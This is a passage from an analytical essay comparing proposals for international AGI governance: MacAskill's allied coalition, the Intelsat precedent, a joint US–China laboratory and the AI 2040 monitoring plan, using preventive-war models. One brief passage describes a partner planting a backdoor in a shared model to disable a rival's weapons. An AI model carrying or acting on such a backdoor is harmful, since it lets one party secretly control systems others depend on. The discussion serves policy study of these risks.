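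He set out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes it as work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it, partly because he now thinks a fairly mild intelligence explosion is more likely.

MacAskill wants one project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence and becoming a world dictatorship. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), allies could prevent much of the danger by having a real say in only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project day to day.

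### Who would control the project

The founders would be the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, with the limit set at 10^27 arithmetic operations in the draft treaty. Anyone training a larger model would need permission, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

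Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", and the last 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models and when to deploy them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

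MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the separate agreement of the founders. Without it, the United States could make even the major decisions alone if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale, because its 52 points would then make up at least two thirds of the remaining votes.

The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. MacAskill admits that Washington might refuse this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

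The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the means of decrypting them among the founders. He mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one method. The project would hide the key in the curve of a degree-five polynomial and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to recover the key, but five reveal nothing about it. Four founders could therefore block decryption, but six allies could also decrypt the weights without the United States, which an American president might object to.

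Secret sharing protects weights only while they are in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and half the computers would be on American soil. Unless the chips kept the weights hidden, a government that seized a working data centre might get them without anyone else's share of the key.

### How Intelsat began and changed

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite network, a technology in which America led. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other countries.

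The United States could have built the Intelsat satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States sought partners because it needed ground stations abroad and wanted to win over developing countries, which would be harder if it imposed a system on them. Officials also expected that, without an international project, the telephone company AT&T would build a network that served only rich countries.

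The US government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations to save time. Twenty-two European governments invited the Americans and Canadians to talks in Rome in February 1964, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964). That June, Soviet officials told American negotiators that the plan was discriminatory. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records the Americans' reply that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

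The interim agreement of August 1964, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 of 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. Later members could hold at most 17 votes between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States could never have fewer than about 50.6 votes.

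Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. But after 60 days of deadlock, some decisions, including those on launches and contracts, needed only 8.5 votes beyond the American ones. The Europeans could therefore only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

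Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate its rules. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) set out the permanent rules, which came into force in 1973.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 per cent, falling to no less than about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent on the board | 52 per cent |
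| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition to 1979 | A board of governments, which hires AI companies |
| Duration | Until members agreed permanent rules | Until Intelsat's privatisation in 2001 | Until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner |

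The United States lost its absolute veto in 1973, when the other governors became able to overrule it unless at least three of them took its side. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink and the Europeans to bargain harder later. With AGI, the American lead might instead be greatest just when permanent rules were due, and Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence.

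### The Soviet answer to Intelsat

The United States invited the Soviet Union to join Intelsat in 1964. But according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), the Soviet Union would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes. Moscow denounced Intelsat as a tool of American business and in 1967 proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, to its allies. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik International System* (1971) gave every member one vote and put the headquarters in Moscow. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to control Intersputnik anyway, because no other member had the rockets or satellites.

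Intersputnik never caught up with Intelsat. In May 1972 it had nine members, all communist, and was still testing a prototype satellite, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven usable satellites. The United States also used its rockets to discourage competition. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a paper from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, advised against launching satellites that might undermine Intelsat, even for Canada, partly because a looser policy would help Intersputnik.

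Intelsat shows that the United States can share control of an important technology even when it doesn't have to, but it is a poor test of how an excluded rival would react to AGI. The Soviet Union lost some prestige and influence because of Intelsat, but the project did not threaten its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union also had its own communications satellites from 1965. With so little at stake, it could build a slower system and wait. By 1972 the CIA thought Moscow wanted limited cooperation, and the two governments had agreed to use both countries' satellites for the emergency hotline between them.

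China was in a similar position to the Soviet Union. The government in Taiwan signed the 1964 agreement as the Republic of China, but the communist government in Beijing could not join because it did not belong to the International Telecommunication Union.

### Other designs

Several other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests merging the leading AI efforts into one very secure, safe and transparent project, run by a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow. *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, describes a smaller version run by the European Union. It would have a single base for researchers and up to five computing sites, and "like-minded" countries outside the EU could join. A European laboratory seems less likely to frighten Beijing, because it would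 start well behind the American companies.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti also helped to write, proposes a joint laboratory called GUARD, but countries would first adopt rules to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those rules.

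All these plans except the European one depend on stopping competitors. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have made the Soviet Union a member of the authority that owned the dangerous plants. But a ban China had not agreed to would be a demand from its rivals, who would have to decide what to do if China refused.

### Why a coalition might alarm China more than America alone

MacAskill acknowledges that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to include China than a global project under the United Nations, which could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government. Countries left out might therefore steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres.

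In the model of preventive war, the coalition is the rising state A and China is B. With the same numbers as before (V = 100, p1 = 0.5 and a war that costs each side 10), China attacks if its loss from the shift in power, (p2 − p1)V, is more than 25. If the United States alone would raise its later chance of victory to 0.7, China's loss is 20 and it stays at peace. If allies' money, chips and researchers raise that chance to 0.85, the loss is 35 and China is better off attacking.

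Allies would also raise China's cost of war, because China would have to hit data centres in as many as nine countries, most of which already have defence treaties with the United States. If the cost rose from 10 to more than 20, peace would hold again. Forethought similarly says that a coalition's greater power would make outsiders' threats less likely to work. But this peace relies on China being too weak to object, and it gives China a reason to act before the coalition is ready.

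The allies might not add that much to an American project. Countries would invest in proportion to their equity, so the other founders would add about 29 cents to every American dollar. The United States already gets much of what it needs from Dutch and Japanese chip-equipment makers. Training runs three to ten times larger would come mainly from governments spending far more, which an American crash programme could do without allies. The coalition's most distinctive effect on the balance of power might be to deny chips to China, since MacAskill hopes that its members would stop suppliers from selling them to countries that are not in good standing.

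China already trains some of the world's strongest models. Unless it stopped, it would be breaking the coalition's rules from the start and would lose all AI-related trade with the members. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil to make it end its war in China. Japan's leaders saw their stocks running down and attacked that December while they still could. China is much less dependent on foreign chips than Japan was on foreign oil, but an embargo during an intelligence explosion could make China's leaders feel that they too were running out of time.

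### What the coalition would offer outsiders

To stay in good standing and avoid the embargo, a country would have to show that it was not training frontier models without permission, and refrain from attacking members, by hacking or otherwise. In return it would get a share of the profits, paid access to the project's models, and the right to trade in products made with AI. The coalition would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable. Only members could buy the most advanced chips.

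Even a large country would get only a small share of the profits from the reserved 10 per cent. Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries in good standing, and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 1 per cent of total profits, compared with 52 per cent for the United States.

These benefits add another term to the right side of the condition for war, equal to their value to China multiplied by the chance that the coalition keeps providing them. In the example where p2 is 0.85, that term has to reach 10 to prevent war. A 1 per cent share of a prize worth 100 adds only 1, even if China is certain to receive it. A package worth 20 would be enough if China thought the coalition was at least 50 per cent likely to keep providing it.

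The coalition could later withdraw nearly all of what it offers China. It could cut off China's access to the models in seconds and freeze China's profits, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The promise to respect sovereignty is the most valuable part of the offer, but also the hardest to believe because of the commitment problem.

The members would also judge which countries are in good standing. Under MacAskill's plan this is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes, and the founders hold just enough, at 67 per cent. They could therefore strip China of its benefits without any other country's support.

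Benefits would reassure China more if the coalition delivered them early, or if the coalition would lose something by stopping them. The coalition could stop paying a dividend more easily than it could take back a factory or a medicine that China already has. But early transfers with military value would also strengthen China, which the founders want to avoid. Patell and Guest's idea of keeping chips where someone else could seize them would give the coalition something to lose, but MacAskill's proposal puts all the project's compute in founding countries.

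*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* suggests another approach, in which every participating nation could monitor dangerous AI development worldwide and halt it. If China had this power, it would need to trust the coalition's promises less. The United States would object that China could then stop the project whenever it liked. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a determined rival could sabotage the data centres anyway, the United States would be giving up less than it seems.

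### China's invitation to join

MacAskill's most direct answer to the problem of an excluded rival is that China could become a member. He left China out of the founding members because he assumed the United States would not accept it, but he wants the project to encourage China to join and buy equity. China could then vote and buy advanced chips. With more than 1 per cent of the investment, it could also sit on the board, where it would learn much more about the project than it could from outside.

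This is a far better offer than the one the Soviet Union turned down. But even if China bought all 23 per cent of the equity for sale, the founders could outvote it on every major decision, by a third of a percentage point. They could also refuse to admit China at all. If admitted, China would have to stop its own frontier training, but as a later member it would have no kill switch, no share of the decryption key and none of the project's data centres.

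Beijing would thus give up its best means of catching up in exchange for a minority vote. A Chinese government that already regarded uncontrolled AI as the greatest danger might accept, but one that mainly feared American power would probably do what Moscow did and build its own system. Forethought says it proposes these limits because it does not want to give authoritarian countries much formal power over what might become a world government. That aim is reasonable, but the limits make the offer less useful for preventing war.

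### Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group

MacAskill excludes Taiwan from the coalition's founding members to make Chinese membership more likely, although its chip factories would make it an obvious choice. He would let Taiwan join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the Olympics.

Leaving Taiwan off the list of founders would remove one easy reason for Beijing to refuse, and the coalition would lose little by it. But the coalition would still rely on Taiwanese factories and want priority access to their chips. The more it depended on Taiwan, the more China could gain from a blockade.

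### Governments that restrain one another

Several governments would find it harder to misuse the project than a single government would. MacAskill argues that each founding country would fear domination by the others and demand checks, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. Karl Mueller thought this kind of restraint might reassure Beijing.

The kill switches could make this restraint strong. Suppose Washington prepared to use the project's AI against China, and each of the eight other founders had a 30 per cent chance of shutting it down. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. But their decisions would not be independent, because they are mostly allies of the United States, they would see much of the same intelligence, and some, such as Japan, have their own reasons to fear China. In a crisis they might all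 support Washington.

The allies' interests also differ from China's. They would have strong reason to stop an American president from using AI to dominate them, but less reason to stop the coalition from pressuring China. The United States would decide most questions anyway with its 52 per cent share. The safeguards therefore protect the project's members more than a country outside it.

### A bigger lead and slower development

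MacAskill's strongest reply may be that a coalition far ahead of its competitors could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without losing its lead.

Slower progress could also reduce the risk of war, because that risk depends mostly on how far power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, a sudden shift of 35 percentage points leads to war, but the same shift in two steps of 17.5 points does not, because each step is below the 25 points that would make war worthwhile.

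But the coalition would have to build its lead before it could slow down, and MacAskill accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. During that time China would see enormous new data centres and a government programme designed to be decisively ahead, and it would have to trust that the coalition would pause later. Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead has the same weakness, though nine governments might be somewhat more likely than one to keep their promise to pause. China could be more confident of a pause if its inspectors could monitor the data centres, but the draft treaty gives outsiders no right to inspect the project, even though it requires them to prove that they are not training certain systems themselves.

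## A joint US–China AI laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose that the United States and China set up and run the best AI laboratory in the world as equal partners. Both countries would then get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would have to fear the other's lead. A coalition of democracies, by contrast, would offer China at most a minority share in a project that its rivals controlled.

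### Why share AI rather than ban it

A month earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib compared the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but two runners who start level should call off the race if they can. Suppose dominating the world is worth 100 to a country, being dominated is worth 0, and having AI at the same time as its rival is worth 80. The country should then race only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 80 per cent.

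This argument is stronger for China than for the United States. Goldstein and Salib put the best public Chinese model a generation behind the best American one, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also considers China behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them. Goldstein and Salib also accept that an AI race may have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last, so a country that is already winning has more reason to push on. But a big lead in AI carries a risk, because the country falling behind may attack before the race is over.

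Goldstein and Salib call disarmament, the usual remedy for an arms race, a nonstarter for AI because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth that the same systems would produce. A country that builds fewer missiles, by contrast, can spend the money on housing or health care.

A narrower ban would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous advances while everyone keeps using today's safe applications. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a country's own interests. This would still postpone large benefits, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely superintelligence is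 to escape control. Goldstein and Salib take that danger seriously, which weakens their objection to a halt.

### One model for two countries

Their alternative starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. If the United States develops a better model, it can give China a copy and still have its own, so China catches up at once. This was impossible with atomic bombs, because a country that had the blueprints still needed years to build the plants.

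Goldstein and Salib want both countries to help build the best model, so that neither has to rely on the other to share it. If the countries only promised to share their models, either could hand over an inferior one and keep a better one secret.

The proposal would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, would become "OpenSeek". It would have one American and one Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would soon have more compute than anyone else.

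The laboratory would train one base model and then fine-tune it, or train it further to adjust its behaviour, into an American and a Chinese version suited to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also have roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. A country with the best model but one ten-thousandth of its rival's compute could run only one copy for every 10,000 of the rival's.

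American and Chinese researchers have worked well together before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. But Microsoft owned that laboratory, and few people then thought of AI as a decisive weapon.

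### Could one side build something better in secret?

The laboratory reassures its partners only as long as its models are the best. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, and a joint project could make hiding a separate one even harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led allied project, points out that the more the participants invest together, the less likely it is that any of them is hiding a project of similar size.

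Suppose each country has 100 units of compute. If each puts in more than a third, the laboratory will have more compute than either country has left. If the United States has 100 units and China has only 20, and China puts in all of them, the United States has to put in more than 40 for the laboratory to have more compute than the United States has left.

A secret project could overtake the laboratory without matching its size. It could start from the laboratory's latest model, which both countries would have, and add secret improvements. A government could also use its half of the inference compute to run thousands of copies of the joint model as researchers working on a successor. Both methods would become more effective as the joint model improved.

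Either country could use permitted fine-tuning as cover for making its national version far more capable than the other's, because developers now give models much of their skill after the base model is finished. The partners would therefore have to audit the chips that run models as well as those that train them. Goldstein and Salib think the two countries need transparency only about the very best models, but nobody can rule out that a hidden model is among them.

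A competitor working openly could do as much damage as a secret one. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and others free to compete. If an American company overtook the laboratory without breaking any rule, China would face the same gap as if Washington had cheated. International projects can be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that the ITER fusion reactor is nine years behind schedule and that private companies are on track to overtake it. To stay ahead, the laboratory might need both governments to limit everyone else's training runs.

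Some Americans would assume from the start that China was cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy expects Beijing to make sure that nobody in China obeys any agreed AI rules. It says Germany did the same with the Versailles Treaty, and the Soviet Union with nuclear arms control. These analogies are weak evidence about China's intentions, but officials who believed them might start a secret American project as insurance, and Beijing would have equal reason to fear it.

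### Equal models and unequal power

Goldstein and Salib say that if both countries had powerful AI, the present balance of power would survive. But that balance includes an American lead in AI, which the laboratory would end. China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of world manufacturing, compared with about 17 per cent for the United States, so it could probably build more of the same AI-designed drones. But the United States has more nuclear weapons, stronger allies and better chips. It isn't clear which country would gain more from equal access to AI, and either might conclude that it was losing.

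The equal split of compute would probably be harder for Washington to accept than the shared model. If the United States had 100 units of inference compute and China had 20, an equal split would require the United States to give China 40. American policy aims at nearly the opposite. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wants as much as possible of the world's AI output to come from American models on American hardware.

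In *America First Meets Safety First*, published in AI Frontiers, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that Washington cannot limit China's supply of computing power for ever. They add that a tenfold increase in computing power improves a model's performance by much less than ten times. This reduces the value of an advantage in training compute, but not in inference, where ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of a model.

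The partners would also have to keep renewing the split. Suppose each country starts with 60 units, and each year American capacity doubles while China's grows by half. After three years the United States would have 480 units and China about 200. To prevent this, the partners would have to keep moving chips across the Pacific or limit how many each country could add.

Equal power might not be stable anyway. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) argues, as Fearon does, that a country without AGI could protect its own territory if nuclear deterrence still worked. But it might lose proxy wars, and the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Neither country would then face conquest, so the joint laboratory would mainly keep either one from winning smaller conflicts too easily.

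If AI can destroy a nuclear arsenal, the laboratory might give both countries the means to disarm each other. Whichever country struck first would win, and in Fearon's $100 game, if the advantage of striking first is large enough, there is no deal that both sides prefer to war. Goldstein and Salib describe how frightened governments might try to keep their deterrent, for example by letting more people order a launch or setting weapons to fire automatically. Giving both countries equally capable models would not remove these temptations. The laboratory would have to favour work that protects both arsenals over work that threatens them, but the two are hard to separate. For example, research on finding submarines also shows how to hide them.

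Patell and Guest ask whether preserving a balance of AI capabilities might prevent war better than promises of restraint. This would at least depend less on good intentions, but the two countries would have to balance much more than their AI models.

### Who holds the weights and the buildings?

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be or who would hold the model weights. If the laboratory and the weights were all in one country, that country's government could seize them. If each country ran its own version of the model on its own computers, both would have the weights and neither would gain by seizing them. Putting campuses of equal size in each country would make a breakup more even, because each side would keep roughly half the chips.

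A partner that has the joint model's weights can use or alter them as it likes. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that when a model's weights are public, anyone can alter and use it with little or no oversight. A government could likewise remove the safeguards from its copy of the joint model, so the partners would have to settle any safety questions before distributing the weights.

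The two governments could instead keep the weights in a neutral country, much as Patell and Guest suggest for chips. Neither would then have a copy to alter, but their armed forces would not want to depend on foreign computers in a war.

A merged staff would make theft and sabotage easier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists insiders among the most serious threats to model weights and cites a 2024 RAND recommendation to give fewer people access to them. It also mentions a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Goldstein and Salib reply that leaks between the partners are an advantage because researchers on both sides would learn from each other. This is true of ideas used in the joint model, but a researcher could take the same ideas to a secret project at home.

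Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in joint research might plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control or disable a system. If both armed forces used versions of the same base model, a backdoor planted by one country's engineers might let that country switch off the other's weapons in a war. Each military would probably want a model it had trained itself, and that model would look like a secret project to the other side.

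### Would the laboratory speed up an intelligence explosion?

A laboratory with most of the two countries' best researchers and chips could make faster progress than either country alone. For example, if research speed grew with the square root of staff and compute, doubling both would make research about 40 per cent faster. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to be more careful than two rivals, because neither partner would fall behind the other by spending time on safety.

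Both effects are plausible. Like MacAskill's coalition, the laboratory could slow down at a dangerous moment but would also reach that moment sooner. It could slow down only while the partners were confident that no company, third country or secret project would overtake it. The partners would also have a reason to hurry, because the laboratory must stay at the frontier for their sharing to be believable.

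The equal control that Goldstein and Salib propose could make a pause easier or harder. If every major training run needed both governments' approval, either could block a run it considered too dangerous. But if a pause needed both to agree, the less cautious government could prevent it.

### How other countries would react

Few countries could compete with the laboratory. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. American private investment reached $110 billion, and Chinese investment was on course for $98 billion in 2025.

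Some other countries might work together to compete with the laboratory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty and security. A joint US–China laboratory would give them a much stronger reason to try. Japan and other American allies might also fear that the United States would sacrifice their interests to preserve its partnership with China.

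Russia would be in the most dangerous position, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but little prospect of matching the laboratory. An attack would risk war with both superpowers, so theft or covert sabotage seems more likely. The partners might reduce these fears by selling access to the models widely. They would also have to convince other governments that they did not intend to run the world together.

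### When fear of a breakdown leads to war

In the original worked example, the declining state, B, prefers war when it expects to lose more than 25 from the shift in power. Without sharing, it expected to lose 45. Suppose the laboratory keeps the two countries exactly level for as long as it works, but B believes there is a probability q that A will seize or outpace it. The expected shift is then 0.45q and B's expected loss is 45q, so B prefers war only when q is above 25/45, or about 0.56.

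B could therefore accept a laboratory that it thought slightly more likely to fail than to last. The threshold depends heavily on the value of the later prize and the losses from war, as these illustrative figures show.

| Value of the later prize | Cost of war to each side | B prefers war when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 56 per cent |
| 200 | 10 | 28 per cent |
| 300 | 10 | 19 per cent |
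| 100 | 60 | Never |
| 300 | 60 | 93 per cent |

Small annual risks also add up. If B puts the laboratory's chance of failing at 15 per cent each year, the chance that it fails within five years is about 56 per cent, right at the first threshold.

B might also break out first. If r is the chance that B ends up with the 45-point advantage, the expected shift against B is 0.45(q − r), which is zero when the two chances are equal. But if B fears being dominated much more than it would enjoy dominating, as Goldstein and Salib assume in their footrace, equal chances don't cancel out, and B may be frightened even though the laboratory treats both sides fairly.

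A visible breakdown would change B's estimate suddenly. Suppose B starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that A has a secret project that will succeed, then finds some of A's chips missing from their registered sites. If chips would go missing in 80 per cent of cases where A has such a project and 10 per cent of cases where A is innocent, B's suspicion rises to 47 per cent and its expected loss to 21, still below 25. A second, independent sign of the same strength, such as the recall of A's best researchers, raises the suspicion to 88 per cent and the expected loss to about 39. B now has a reason to attack, although it was content with the laboratory shortly before and there is still a one in eight chance that A is innocent.

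The decision would come at a very dangerous time. The joint model would be more powerful than when the laboratory began, so the winner of a new race could pull ahead faster. B would also know that A's advantage was not yet complete and that it might lose the chance to act if it waited for better evidence. If A expected B to think this way, it might strike first or rush to complete its advantage. A breakdown that B didn't notice would be less likely to start a war, but it could leave B unable to resist A.

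The harm a war would do would still restrain both sides, unless the later prize were large enough. For verification, Goldstein and Salib point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. They acknowledge that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and think this makes it more urgent to ease tensions over Taiwan and elsewhere. The breakdown also shows that inspections can stop when each side most needs them.

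### Joint safety research without joint development

The two countries could cooperate on making AI safe while each built its own systems. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed even if an international agency or a joint monopoly failed. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about alignment. Joint research would also make whichever country deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. Some of the benefit requires no agreement, because one country can publish a solution and the others will probably want to use it.

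The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

AI safety work is not always easy to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint project might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. They find fewer problems with shared protocols and verification research than with shared computing infrastructure or tests of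 dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, for example, may reveal sensitive information. Even in verification research, a partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance grew under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy broke down.

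Safety research would do less than a working joint laboratory to avert a preventive war, because it would not narrow the gap in power. It could even make American domination seem more likely. If China thought the United States had a 50 per cent chance of keeping control of its superintelligence, China's expected loss from American domination would be 22.5, half of the original 45. If better safety research raised that chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss would be 40.5, which is above the threshold for war. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten China, so the research would remove another reason to attack.

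The Chinese writers who favour cooperation tend to want this more modest kind. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian calls for expert dialogues, joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about AI incidents. Sun Chenghao proposes joint risk assessment and AI projects for the public good in areas such as disaster warning, but thinks a lack of trust makes cooperation on strategic weapons difficult. He also says the two countries are not trying to form a "G2" to govern AI between them. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, who like Goldstein teaches at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a joint committee to develop tests for power-seeking AI, cooperation against malicious groups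 and closer academic ties. None of the three proposes a joint laboratory to build frontier models.

American proposals are similarly limited. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want official talks to cover only shared technical dangers and leave out Chinese access to American models. OpenAI, one of the companies Goldstein and Salib would merge, said in May 2026 that it would support a global AI body with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. But the United States would lead that body, which would govern AI rather than build it.

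## The AI 2040 plan for separate companies under joint US–China control

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would keep leading AI companies separate rather than merge two of them into one laboratory, as Goldstein and Salib propose. The American and Chinese governments would jointly monitor and limit the companies. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

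AI 2040 is a year-by-year story in which the US and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors recommend this plan rather than forecast it. They try to predict what would happen if governments followed their advice, but put the chance of anything like the plan being tried at only 5 to 20 per cent. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even with the plan in place.

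### Open research under a common ceiling

The two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could check that each chip goes to a licensed customer. The governments would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The plan predicts that each side would find at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips. Owners would then have to move their chips to audited sites, where each government could see what the other country's companies were doing.

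Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep competing, but they would have to publish their research as they did it, including model designs and training methods. They would keep the model weights secret. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from auditors, who might miss an experiment that began after they left or that a company passed off as safety research. Rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to notice such experiments.

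Each government would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above them, and would complain if another government allowed something that frightened it. The cooperating governments, called the Consortium, would at first be just the United States and China. Within a year or two they would bring in other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes open research as the main mechanism for deciding the rules.

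Training would stop for about six months in 2029 while engineers installed monitoring equipment. From the early 2030s the two governments would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. The authors think people could still control such systems, which would be put to work on alignment. The pause could last until alignment was solved, and in the story it ends in 2040.

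In the model of preventive war, the plan lowers p2 because a six-month lead would no longer grow into an overwhelming one. It also avoids a weakness of the joint laboratory, which an outside company could overtake. Under the plan, a company that made a breakthrough would have to show it to everyone. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China, though he assumes Chinese spies already get much of the research. In return, the deal would preserve some of America's lead in compute.

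### Looking for the missing chips

AI 2040 assumes that a government would hide the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and use them to train the most dangerous AI it could. It works through a case in which China builds a secret project under a hydroelectric power station, and calculates how much electricity and how many smuggled chips the project would need. According to Alexander, its authors think such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

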